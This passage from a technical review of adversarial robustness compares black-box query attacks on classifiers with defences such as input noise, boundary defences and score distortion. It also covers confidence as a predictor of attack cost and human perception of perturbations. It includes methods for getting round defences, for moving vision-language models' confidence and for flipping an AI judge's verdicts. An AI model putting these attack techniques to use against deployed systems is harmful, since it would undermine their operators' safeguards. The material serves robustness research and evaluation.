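| Overconfident copy | Corrected | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| DDi training | Unchanged | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi training | Corrected | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

The overconfident copy looked about three times as robust as the ordinary model, and correcting the temperature removed nearly all of the difference. Under the fourth attack, BAE, accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 37.7%, and it returned to 31.4% after the correction.

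Extreme underconfidence can also hide an attack's progress. Raina and colleagues made another copy with an average confidence of 50.00007%, and its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.2%. In 32-bit arithmetic, only about a dozen values lie between 50% and 50.00007%, so many changes to a review would receive the same score. Here the standard temperature correction lowered accuracy only to 31.5%. Choosing the temperature that made the attack most successful on a separate set of reviews lowered it to 22.0%, but this takes more queries because each temperature tried requires a new round of attacks.

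Some gains remained after the correction. When Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 21.1% to 35.2%, with the temperature corrected in both cases. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one percentage point. Temperature correction can therefore distinguish lasting gains from those that existed only because the scores were saturated. Raina and colleagues recommend it for every robustness test.

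### Disturbing answers near the boundary

Some defenders make the classifier's answers less informative, for instance by adding random noise to every image a user submits. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that the effect depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the small test perturbations that the searcher uses to estimate a gradient. Their upper limit on the number of queries grows with the square of the sum of this ratio and 0.71. If the noise and the test perturbations are equal in size, the limit is 5.8 times as high as without the defence.

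But an upper limit does not show that a search needs that many queries. *Dashed Line Defense* makes this objection and also calls the smoothness assumptions behind the limit unrealistic. In one of Qin and colleagues' own tests, NES almost never failed when the two kinds of noise were equal. The searcher can also use larger test perturbations, although these make the gradient estimate less accurate. When Qin and colleagues increased the size of these perturbations from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

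Noise strong enough to obstruct a search for adversarial examples also causes mistakes on unaltered images. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack by almost 13 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by almost 30.

They therefore add the noise only when confidence is below a threshold. Most genuine images are classified confidently and would be unaffected. A label-only search, however, has to explore the decision boundary, where no class can have a probability above 50%. They tested the idea with PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed for classifiers that give random answers. It had 20,000 queries per image and an L2 limit of 3. With noise of 0.05, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

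| Confidence below which the defence adds noise | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 1 (every image) | 82% | 71% |

A threshold of 0.8 preserves almost all of the classifier's accuracy, but resistance to attack is 12 points lower than when noise is added to every image. The figures measured under attack come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of about five points.

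Other results in the same paper show how unreliable such measurements can be. On ImageNet, PopSkipJump failed against the undefended classifier on 97% of images, with 40,000 queries and an L2 limit of 21. In tests by Chen and colleagues, HopSkipJump had reached a median distortion of 0.84 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with half as many queries. The newer attack, PopSkipJump, was probably not working properly on these images. On CIFAR-100, Zimmer and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of noise and attacked with SurFree. As they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, accuracy under attack was successively 79%, 47%, 90%, 51%, 94%, 85%, 49% and 85%. These swings are too large to be sampling error and do not look like a steady change in boundary distance.

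Aithal and Li (*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) leave the image unchanged and add noise to the output probabilities when confidence is low. With a confidence threshold of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The success rate fell from 96.5% to 2% for targeted SimBA attacks, from 100% to 8% for a targeted NES attack, and to zero for targeted label-only attacks. These tests used 100 images.

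A threshold of 0.3 does not cover the whole boundary. Where two classes hold nearly all the probability, each has almost 50% at the boundary, so the defence adds no noise. An untargeted search that crosses there would receive accurate answers throughout. The threshold has to be at least 0.5 to cover every crossing, and Aithal and Li measured a drop of nearly 5 points in ImageNet accuracy for thresholds above 0.6.

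### Distorting scores at every confidence

Several newer defences change the scores at all levels of confidence but always preserve the predicted label. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, adjusts the scores so that, over some ranges, the attack appears to be progressing when the true gap is widening. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random factor for each query. A factor of 10 turns a gap of 4 into 40, so some of the answers are saturated.

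*Dashed Line Defense* divides the range of possible gaps into narrow bands. In alternate bands, the reported gap rises when the true gap falls, so a searcher cannot tell which of two candidates is closer to the boundary. The defence was tested on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.05. The test also included three versions of the attack adapted to deal with misleading scores. For a WideResNet-50, the percentages of images still classified correctly were:

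| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most successful of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| AAA, linear version | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| AAA, sine version | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

The linear version of AAA had the best result against the standard attack and the worst of any defence against an adapted one. Most of its apparent protection depended on the searcher's trust in the scores. Dashed Line Defense lost much less protection, but the last column covers only the attacks that the defence's designers tried.

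Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use the network's own gradients to choose misleading scores. Their defence looks for probabilities that imply a search direction as different as possible from the true one, while limiting the change to the scores. They compared it with earlier defences on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. These are the success rates of Square Attack with 1,000 queries:

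| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | L2 limit of 1 | L∞ limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8% | 99.4% |
| Input noise | 1.0 | 24.9% | 80.5% |
| Boundary Defense | 0.6 | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 0 | 12.8% | 47.3% |
| AAA, sine version | 0.1 | 9.8% | 43.4% |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 4.2% | 30.7% |

Boundary Defense did much worse in Javeri and colleagues' tests than in Aithal and Li's. The results are not directly comparable, because Javeri and colleagues ran untargeted attacks and added the noise to the logits instead of the probabilities.

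Successful L∞ attacks averaged 11 queries with gradient confusion, compared with 112 on the undefended network, because the attacks that still succeeded were mostly on images that needed very little searching.

Gradient confusion does not reduce accuracy, but it adds about 15% to the running time and makes the reported probabilities less useful. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise. A tester who groups images by confidence therefore needs the model's original probabilities, because an image may fall in the wrong group if the tester uses the ones the defence returns.

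The evidence from adapted attacks is also limited. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the better of two adapted versions of Square Attack succeeded on 30.1% of images protected by gradient confusion, compared with 40.5% for AAA and 36.2% for Random Logit Scaling. But the unmodified attack succeeded on 33.8% of images protected by gradient confusion under an L∞ limit. If the adapted versions used the same limit, they were weaker than the original, and their results are little evidence of how the defence would fare against a stronger attack.

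A defence that preserves every label leaves the decision boundary where it was, so it cannot change D. An attacker can also ignore the scores and search with labels alone, and the defence has no effect on that search, as both *Dashed Line Defense* and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge. At the L∞ limit used to test Dashed Line Defense, the label-only DPAttack needed only 1,000 queries to fool a related, undefended network on 97.5% of images. These defences can therefore add, at most, the extra queries that a label-only search needs compared with a score-based one, and recent attacks have made that number small.

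Defences that do move the boundary can be more robust. Zimmer and colleagues compared their threshold method with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at the same 91% accuracy on unaltered images. Under PopSkipJump, the adversarially trained classifier withstood attacks on 83% of images and the threshold method on 43%. Under SurFree, which assumes that repeated queries return the same result, the threshold method with JPEG compression withstood attacks on 84% of images and the adversarially trained classifier on 76%.

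### Checks for an evaluator

An evaluator with access to the model can separate distance from search difficulty with a few extra runs:

1. **Inspect the raw outputs.** Count the images whose stored confidence is exactly 1 and the gradient entries that are exactly 0. Record logits wherever possible, and note how many digits the public interface returns.
2. **Attack the logits with gradients.** Use a loss built on logit differences and bypass any softmax or score-altering step. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) did this for an ensemble whose members each applied a softmax before their probabilities were averaged. The test kept doubling the number of PGD iterations until accuracy stopped falling.
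3. **Correct the temperature.** Search on the corrected copy and test the results on the original model. Then repeat the search with the logits divided by 10 and by 100. The labels are the same in every run, so a consistent difference in success comes from the search.
4. **Run a label-only search with and without the defence.** If the defence preserves labels, the two cost-distortion curves should agree apart from random variation.
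5. **Repeat the final query if answers are random.** A single wrong answer may be luck. Decide in advance what share of repeated answers must be wrong for an attack to count as a success.
6. **Include a search designed with the defence in mind.** An attack that takes distorted scores at face value measures only how well the defence works against an uninformed searcher.

The evaluator can then compare the smallest distortion found by any method with the number of queries needed at a fixed ε. Suppose a defence raises the median for a score-based search from 200 queries to 5,000, but gradient and label-only searches still find adversarial examples at an L2 distortion of 0.5. The boundary has not moved, and the 25-fold increase applies only to searches that use the scores. If the smallest distortion rises from 0.5 to 1.0 for every method, the boundary has probably moved further away. If it rises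 for only one method, the evaluator should suspect that the method is failing before concluding that the classifier is more robust.

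## Testing whether confidence predicts the cost

On a linear classifier, a wider logit gap means a longer distance to the boundary, and a longer distance means more queries. Either relationship may not hold in a trained network, because the slope of the logit gap varies between images and a search can need many queries for reasons unrelated to distance. Researchers have mostly tested the two relationships separately.

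### Average confidence rises with distance

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimated the boundary distance of test images for three ordinary networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. They ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on each image, sorted the images by perturbation size, and divided them into ten equal groups. Average confidence and accuracy both rose with distance on all three datasets.

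Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, generally by the most for easily attacked images, and the two nearly matched for the images farthest from the decision boundary. ImageNet was a partial exception, because confidence was relatively well calibrated in the group closest to the boundary. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting. They also found that independently trained copies of each network disagreed most about the probabilities of easily attacked images, so confidence in such an image depends partly on randomness in training.

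Many individual images could be exceptions to these averages. In a group with an average confidence of 75%, every image could be near 75%, or half could be at 50% and half at 100%. In the second case, half the group would be classified with full confidence despite being close to the boundary. The groups also include images that the networks misclassified before any attack, which may account for part of the trend.

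Confidence is of little use for sorting training images. Qin and colleagues note that a network can overfit these images until its confidence in all of them is close to 100%. A tester should therefore use images the network has not trained on.

Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit gap with distance to the decision boundary, image by image. A network's last layer is linear, so in the space of its input features, the distance to the boundary between two classes is exactly the logit gap divided by a constant for that pair. If these constants are similar, the gap ranks images correctly by distance in feature space. If the earlier layers also preserve this order, the gap ranks images correctly by distance in pixels. Ngnawé and colleagues call such a model margin-consistent. They prove that only a margin-consistent model has, for every ε, a cut-off on the gap that perfectly separates the images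 within ε of the boundary from the rest.

They estimated L∞ distances for 10,000 test images with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, mostly on publicly available, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. The Kendall rank correlation between gap and distance reached 0.86. Ignoring ties, this means 93% of image pairs have the same order under both measures. For two of the CIFAR-10 models, the correlation was much weaker, and a cut-off that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged a very large share of the robust ones.

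This is the best evidence that the logit gap can rank individual images by their distance to the decision boundary, but it comes from adversarially trained models. On an undefended network, nearly every image may lie within the usual ε of the boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that differences in distance mean much for such networks.

### Finding the images that are hardest to attack

A harder test is to use confidence to pick out the few images that need an unusually large perturbation. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) compares three ways of finding these images for a WideResNet. The first uses the WideResNet's own confidence, and the second uses the average confidence of three other networks. The third uses a small network trained to detect these images from the internal features of those three other networks, without any access to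 the WideResNet.

They called an image robust if the smallest successful one-step perturbation exceeded an L∞ size of 0.39, which is about 100 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives F1 scores for four definitions of the images to find:

| Images to find | Dataset | Own confidence | Other networks' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust on the WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
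| | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Robust on all four networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Robust on the WideResNet but not on all of the others | CIFAR-10 | 0.486 | 0.485 | 0.422 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.119 | 0.141 | 0.286 |
| Robust on the WideResNet alone | CIFAR-10 | 0.300 | 0.288 | 0.254 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.055 |

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are robust) with recall (the share of robust images that the method flags):

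F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score depends heavily on how common robust images are. If a fraction π of all images are robust, a method that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Raina and Gales report each method's best score over all cut-offs, and one cut-off flags everything, so no reported score can be below 2π/(1 + π). The score of 0.026 therefore implies that at most 1.3% of CIFAR-100 images were robust on all four networks. By the same reasoning, up to 28% of CIFAR-10 images could have been robust on the WideResNet.

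Scores in different rows are therefore not comparable. Within a row, every method is scored on finding the same images, so the gap between 0.026 and 0.565 reflects a real difference in performance. A high score can also be misleading. The WideResNet's own confidence scored 0.845 at finding easily attacked CIFAR-100 images, but flagging every image would score the same if 73% of them were easy to attack.

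The definition of "robust" matters as much. Whether an image is robust on all four networks depends partly on the three other networks, and the WideResNet's confidence contains no direct information about them. In the first two rows, which are the relevant ones for someone testing a single classifier, confidence did better than the detector on CIFAR-10 and much worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, other networks' features therefore contained information about an image's difficulty that the target's own confidence did not.

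A one-step attack can miss closer errors, so some of the "robust" images may be ones on which it worked badly. Raina and Gales repeated the test with eight steps of PGD and a limit of 0.10. In finding images robust on the WideResNet, that model's own confidence scored 0.195 on CIFAR-10 and 0.088 on CIFAR-100, while the detector scored 0.146 and 0.307, the same pattern as in the one-step test. The attacks also ranked the images similarly. The rank correlation between the one-step attack and either PGD or Carlini-Wagner was 0.82 to 0.95.

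### Text classifiers give a weaker answer

Distance is harder to define for text. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) measured it as the smallest change in meaning that altered the classifier's answer, which they estimated by comparing numerical representations of the original and altered texts. They attacked Electra, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews and tweets.

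Electra's own confidence scored an F1 of 0.244 in finding reviews that were easy to attack with TextFooler, which replaces words. A detector trained on three other models scored 0.461. Flagging every review would also score 0.244 if 14% of them were easy to attack, so confidence may have contributed almost nothing. The scores were closer in finding the most robust reviews, at 0.448 for confidence and 0.476 for the detector.

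The detector lost its advantage when Raina and Gales switched to BAE, an attack it had not trained on. Every method scored 0.555 at finding reviews that were easy to attack on all four models. The identical scores suggest that each method's best cut-off flagged every review, which would give 0.555 if 38% of the reviews qualified.

The difficulty of a text for one attack was barely correlated with its difficulty for the other, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.17. Each attack allows different word replacements, so the nearest error for one may be unavailable to another. Four attacks each fooled Electra on 61% to 76% of reviews, but at least one of the four succeeded on 97%. A large measured distance in text is therefore largely due to the attack's rules. Image attacks with the same norm and limit all search the same set of perturbations, so the weak results for text are little evidence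 of whether confidence is a useful predictor for images.

### Query costs differ widely between images

In *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages* (2018), Suya, Evans and Tian attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images of cats, trying to make a network label each one "ship" with an L2 distortion of at most 3. The ZOO attack averaged 32,590 queries per image. AutoZOOM, a more efficient version, averaged 4,263, but it reached its limit of 10,000 queries without success on about 180 images. Those failures used 84% of its queries, so its successful searches averaged about 1,000.

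An attacker who needs only some of the images can avoid those that take the most queries. Suya and colleagues attacked images in order of the probability that the network originally gave to the target class, "ship". With AutoZOOM, the first 50 successes took 3.7% as many queries as in random order, and 1.5 times the minimum possible with hindsight. This is good evidence that a network's scores can predict how many queries an attack needs, but the target class's probability is not the same as confidence. When the network is 99% confident in another class, "ship" can have a probability of at most 1%, but at 60% confidence it may have even less, because other classes can hold the remainder.

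*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019), a larger study from the following year, found similar differences with NES, which estimates the gradient from random noise patterns. On ImageNet, the tenth of the images that needed the fewest queries averaged 1,522, compared with an overall mean of 14,828. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 51 and 933. The attacks were targeted and started from images that already fooled other networks. Suya and colleagues sorted the images by query count after the attack, so the figures show how many queries a perfect predictor could save, but not whether confidence is a good predictor.

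### Ordering images by the logit gap

Suya and colleagues then tested a predictor that a searcher can calculate in advance. For an untargeted search, it is

score margin = ln(probability of the original class) − ln(probability of its closest rival)

This margin is exactly the logit gap. For a targeted search, they subtracted the logarithm of the target's probability from that of the highest other class. They attacked the images with the smallest margins first, using AutoZOOM with an L∞ limit of 0.05. These are the total queries needed for a given number of successes, from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images:

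| Model and goal | Successes | Lowest possible | Smallest margin first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, untargeted | 10 | 34 | 1,070 | 25,005 |
| | 50 | 581 | 1,765 | 130,284 |
| | 100 | 2,002 | 3,502 | 261,883 |
| Ordinary ImageNet model, targeted | 1 | 7,492 | 32,490 | 22,178 |
| | 2 | 16,590 | 58,665 | 66,532 |
| | 5 | 49,255 | 89,541 | 199,595 |
| | 10 | 114,832 | 257,594 | 421,365 |

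The CIFAR-10 result is even stronger than it looks, because 1,000 of the queries go to reading the scores of the 1,000 images. Excluding those, the attacks behind the first ten successes probably took only about 70 queries, and those behind the first 100 took about 2,500, compared with a minimum of 2,002. For the images that were easiest to attack, the logit gap was therefore an excellent guide to how many queries an attack would take.

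Much of the saving in queries came from avoiding failures. AutoZOOM succeeded on 64.3% of these images and used an average of 1,692 queries per image, including failures. Each failure used the full limit of 4,000 queries, so successful searches averaged about 410. A tester who gave up sooner would waste fewer queries on failures when attacking images in random order, so ordering the images would save less. The result also covers only the easiest tenth of the images, so it does not show that the gap can rank the difficult ones.

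On ImageNet, ordering appeared to increase the number of queries needed for the first success. However, the random-order figures all match the average number of queries per success (2,632 on CIFAR-10 and 44,354 on ImageNet) multiplied by n − 0.5, where n is the number of successes. The random-order figure for the first ImageNet success, 22,178, is therefore only half the average. Ordering took 27% fewer queries than the full average. Neither comparison is reliable with only one success. For ten successes, ordering reduced queries by about 40%, still far less than the 96% on CIFAR-10.

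Suya and colleagues suggest that ImageNet models overfit to natural images, so the scores for an unaltered image are a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. But the two tests also differed in other ways. One attack was untargeted, and the other aimed for the class with the lowest predicted probability. The CIFAR-10 model was adversarially trained and had ten classes, whereas the ImageNet model was undefended and had 1,000.

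Ordering can work well for targeted attacks, as it did in the earlier cats-to-ships test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. But the choice of target class can affect how many queries an attack needs. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tested this with an attack that builds its perturbations on substitute models and queries the attacked model only to adjust them. On 100 ImageNet images, the attack took an average of 1.02 queries when the target was the second most likely class, and it succeeded on every image. When the target was the least likely class, it took 2.20 queries and succeeded on 97% of the images. The images and the model's confidence in them were the same in both cases. To isolate the effect of overfitting, a tester would have to run targeted and untargeted searches on the same model and images.

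### The starting point changes the cost

Suya and colleagues also tested whether a perturbed image that already fools other networks is a better starting point than the original image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, starting from the perturbed images reduced AutoZOOM's average from 1,203 queries per success to 276. Some of these images fooled the target immediately, but the average still fell from 2,143 to 781 when they were excluded.

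On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, starting points from ordinary networks reduced the number of queries by only 4%, while those from adversarially trained networks reduced it by 20%. Each comparison used the same original images, so their confidence and distance to the boundary were the same. A query count therefore measures how difficult an image is for a particular search from a particular starting point.

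These experiments also give some support to the overfitting explanation. On ImageNet, ten successes with the better starting points and an ordered search took 78,844 queries. About three of the ten images fooled the target immediately, so the other seven took roughly 11,000 queries each, or 36% of the average for such searches. From the original images, ordering reduced the queries per success only to 58% of the average. The scores therefore seem more informative once the image has been altered. But altering the image also changes how far it is from an adversarial example, so overfitting may not be the reason.

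The difficulty of finding an adversarial example also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Zheng and colleagues examined images that PGD could attack successfully using gradients, but on which NES, without access to gradients, needed many more queries or failed. Needing many queries therefore doesn't prove that the nearest adversarial example is far away, even when the model's scores are accurate.

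### Counting gradient steps

With gradient access, another way to measure difficulty is to count the steps PGD takes before the classifier makes a mistake. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this count during training to give more weight to images near the boundary. It estimates each image's distance from the boundary as the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

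This estimate assumes that each step makes similar progress toward the decision boundary. But PGD keeps the total change to each pixel within ε, so later steps may rearrange the perturbation without making it larger. With an L∞ limit of ε = 8 grey levels and steps of 2, the perturbation can reach its maximum size after four steps. An image first misclassified at step 10 is therefore not necessarily further from the boundary than one first misclassified at step 5.

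In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found an image on which PGD nearly stopped making progress at step 14 and had not succeeded by the limit of 50 steps. The count of 50 made the image look very robust, but it reflected a failure of the search, since a version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded at step 15.

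The step count is also coarse. With a limit of 10 steps, a score of 10 can mean that an image is robust or that it was about to be misclassified. Wang and colleagues propose a continuous alternative, the probabilistic margin, which is the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable other class. It takes one forward pass and does not depend on the path of an attack. In their comparison, images that took seven steps had similar margins to those that took nine, and many images had margins far from the typical value for their step count.

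This disagreement does not show which measure is closer to the true distance. Wang and colleagues judged the margin mainly by whether it helped train more robust networks, which is indirect evidence. Like confidence, the margin barely changes when confidence is near 100%, but the logit gap still separates images there.

Suya and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, they first collected the images that fooled it without any searching, then looked for ten more successes. Attacking the remaining images in random order took 26,336 queries. Ordering them by the number of PGD steps on other networks reduced this to 3,465, and ordering them by the target model's own score margin reduced it to 1,248. Part of the margin's advantage may be that it came from the target itself.

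### Moving the confidence without changing the answer

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tested confidence on four newer open models that answer questions about images and have 2 to 12 billion parameters. They tried to lower the models' confidence in correct answers and raise it in wrong ones. With gradient access, they changed pixel values by up to 8/255 and rejected any perturbation that altered the text of the answer.

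The score was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On unaltered images, the median score across seven measures of confidence was between 72% and 83%, depending on the model and the set of questions. After the attack, it was 9% or lower in every case. The seven measures included the probability of the words in the answer, which is the closest equivalent to an image classifier's confidence.

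Khanmohammadi and colleagues show that a model's confidence on an image from an untrusted source may be misleading, because someone who can alter the image slightly can make the model look much more or less certain of the same answer. They did not measure how far the altered images were from a different answer, so their work does not directly test whether confidence predicts how hard it is to change the model's answer.

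In another experiment, a second model judged whether each answer was correct, and a label-only search tried to reverse its judgement. The search reversed about half the judgements. For the strongest combination of models, the judgements that resisted had started an average of 0.335 from the score at which the second model switched between "correct" and "incorrect", compared with 0.047 for those that were reversed. The search took a median of 132 queries to reach its first reversal, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker judges. On average, then, judgements with more decisive scores were harder to reverse, even though the same study showed that an attacker with gradients can easily move confidence.

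### Claims about averages and about single images

The evidence supports using confidence to compare groups of images. When a single model classifies unaltered test images, the groups it classifies more confidently are likely to be further from the boundary on average, and images with very small logit gaps are likely to be easy to attack. A tester can use the gap to choose which images to attack first or to divide a test set into easy and difficult groups. Testers need to measure how well this works for each model, because there were two exceptions among the adversarially trained models and the result on ImageNet was weak.

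Even the best rank correlation, 0.86, leaves about 7% of image pairs in the wrong order. No level of confidence guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary unless the slope of the logits is limited. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves this with a two-class linear model. The rival's logit is always zero, and the predicted class's logit starts at A and falls by n per unit of distance, so the boundary is A/n away. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, the model is 99.995% confident, but a perturbation of length 0.001 reaches the boundary. The proof doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way.

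A confidence cut-off can carry a guarantee if the guarantee is about an average. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the results to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the majority vote. This takes about 2,000 runs of the model per image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the proof with a test that needs less computation. The simplest version accepts an image if its confidence exceeds a cut-off. They choose the cut-off on a separate set of unlabelled images, so that the rate of wrongly accepted images stays below a chosen level even under attack.

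On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues set this rate at 5% for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.14. The quicker test accepted 56.1% of images, with a measured error rate of 2.3%, while the full proof covered 70.1%. The quicker test took one run of the model instead of 1,950, not counting the 50 runs used to choose the label. The 5% limit applies to the average over many future images and many possible calibration sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the limit does not hold for any particular image, class or subgroup.

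To learn how robust a particular image is, a tester has to attack it or prove a lower limit on its distance from the nearest adversarial example. An attack that fails after 10,000 queries does not prove such a limit, even if the model classifies the image with high confidence.

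## Setting search cost against visible noise

An attacker uses extra queries to make a perturbation smaller. If nobody can see the difference between the larger perturbation and the smaller one, those queries achieve nothing. Cost-distortion curves cannot show whether the difference is visible, because a norm measures the size of a change, not its appearance.

### Why equal norms can look different

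An attacker who raises every pixel value in a photograph by 8 grey levels makes it slightly brighter, and few people would notice. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value by 8 levels at random, the picture becomes grainy, even though the L2 and L∞ norms of the change are the same.

The colour of the noise affects how visible it is, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour. The usual conversion to greyscale weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. Raising all three colour values of a pixel by 8 therefore raises its brightness by 8. Raising only the blue value by 13.9 has the same L2 norm but raises the brightness by 1.6.

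Spatial frequency also affects how visible the noise is. From a normal viewing distance, very fine grain blurs together and a very gradual change looks like lighting, while patterns of intermediate size stand out. Enlarging the image or moving closer changes which patterns stand out.

Noise is also easier to see in a smooth area, such as a clear sky, than in foliage. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) used this to hide an attack in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. They measured how varied the grey values are around each pixel, then used a mask to limit the iterative gradient sign attack to the busy regions. They attacked 80 ImageNet photographs with and without the mask, requiring the network to be 99% confident in the wrong class both times. Thirty-five people saw each original paired with itself, with the ordinary attacked image and with the masked one. They saw each pair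 for five seconds and said whether the two images were identical.

On average, participants called images from the ordinary attack identical to the originals less than half the time, and images from the masked attack more than half the time. But they called the masked pairs identical significantly less often than truly identical pairs, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that people do not perceive the masked images as different from the originals.

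Confining the noise can also lengthen the search. On one photograph, Göpfert and colleagues used random masks that cut the total strength of each step to 43%, 14% and 4%, and the attack took 14, 17 and 86 iterations, respectively. The unmasked pixels also have to change more, so a mask that leaves too few of them makes the noise conspicuous again.

### What SSIM and LPIPS compute

Two measures come closer to human vision than a norm does. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows at the same position in the original and the altered image:

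SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightnesses of the two windows, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and s is their covariance, which is high when the windows vary together. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, keep the ratio stable in dark or flat areas. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

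Random noise of plus or minus 8 grey levels has a variance of 64. In a flat window, it lowers SSIM to 58.5 / (58.5 + 64), or 0.48. In a textured window with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise lowers SSIM only to 0.98. Brightening a flat mid-grey window by 8 levels gives an SSIM of 0.998. SSIM therefore distinguishes between changes with the same norm, and ranks them roughly by how visible they are.

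LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two images through a trained image network and compares the activations at several layers. It adds up the differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a greater difference.

SSIM and LPIPS scores don't depend on the screen, viewing distance or viewing time. Both need the original image, which a reviewer often doesn't have. Testers often calculate SSIM in greyscale, which removes most noise in the blue channel. Averaging SSIM over the whole image also hides local damage. If SSIM falls from one to zero in 1% of the image, the overall score drops by only 0.01. Adversarial noise can change an LPIPS score without changing what a person sees, because LPIPS compares a network's activations. LPIPS scores from different underlying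 networks are not comparable.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured both scores on adversarial images built to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures:

| ε | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

They do not call any of these perturbations imperceptible. In their view, a better score supports a claim of less measured distortion, but only tests with people can show whether the noise is too faint to see.

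### Three studies of what people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels. Each set contained ten birds in five versions, one unaltered and four perturbed with ε at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw an unaltered image with a strongly perturbed one (8/255), then another unaltered image with a barely perturbed one (1/255). They almost always missed the noise at 1/255, but they spotted most of the perturbed images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

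Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found much lower detection rates. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, builds a perturbation on substitute models and uses it against commercial models that answer questions about images. Participants labelled each of 50 images "perturbed" or "clean"; half were perturbed. They spotted 27.4% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

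*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to stop an image generator from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers saw high-resolution portraits side by side with their perturbed versions. They viewed 30 pairs at each noise level, and for each pair chose the first image, the second, or "both images are the same".

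| Images | Task | Spotted at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Label one image at a time | Over 50% | Over 80% | – | No figure given |
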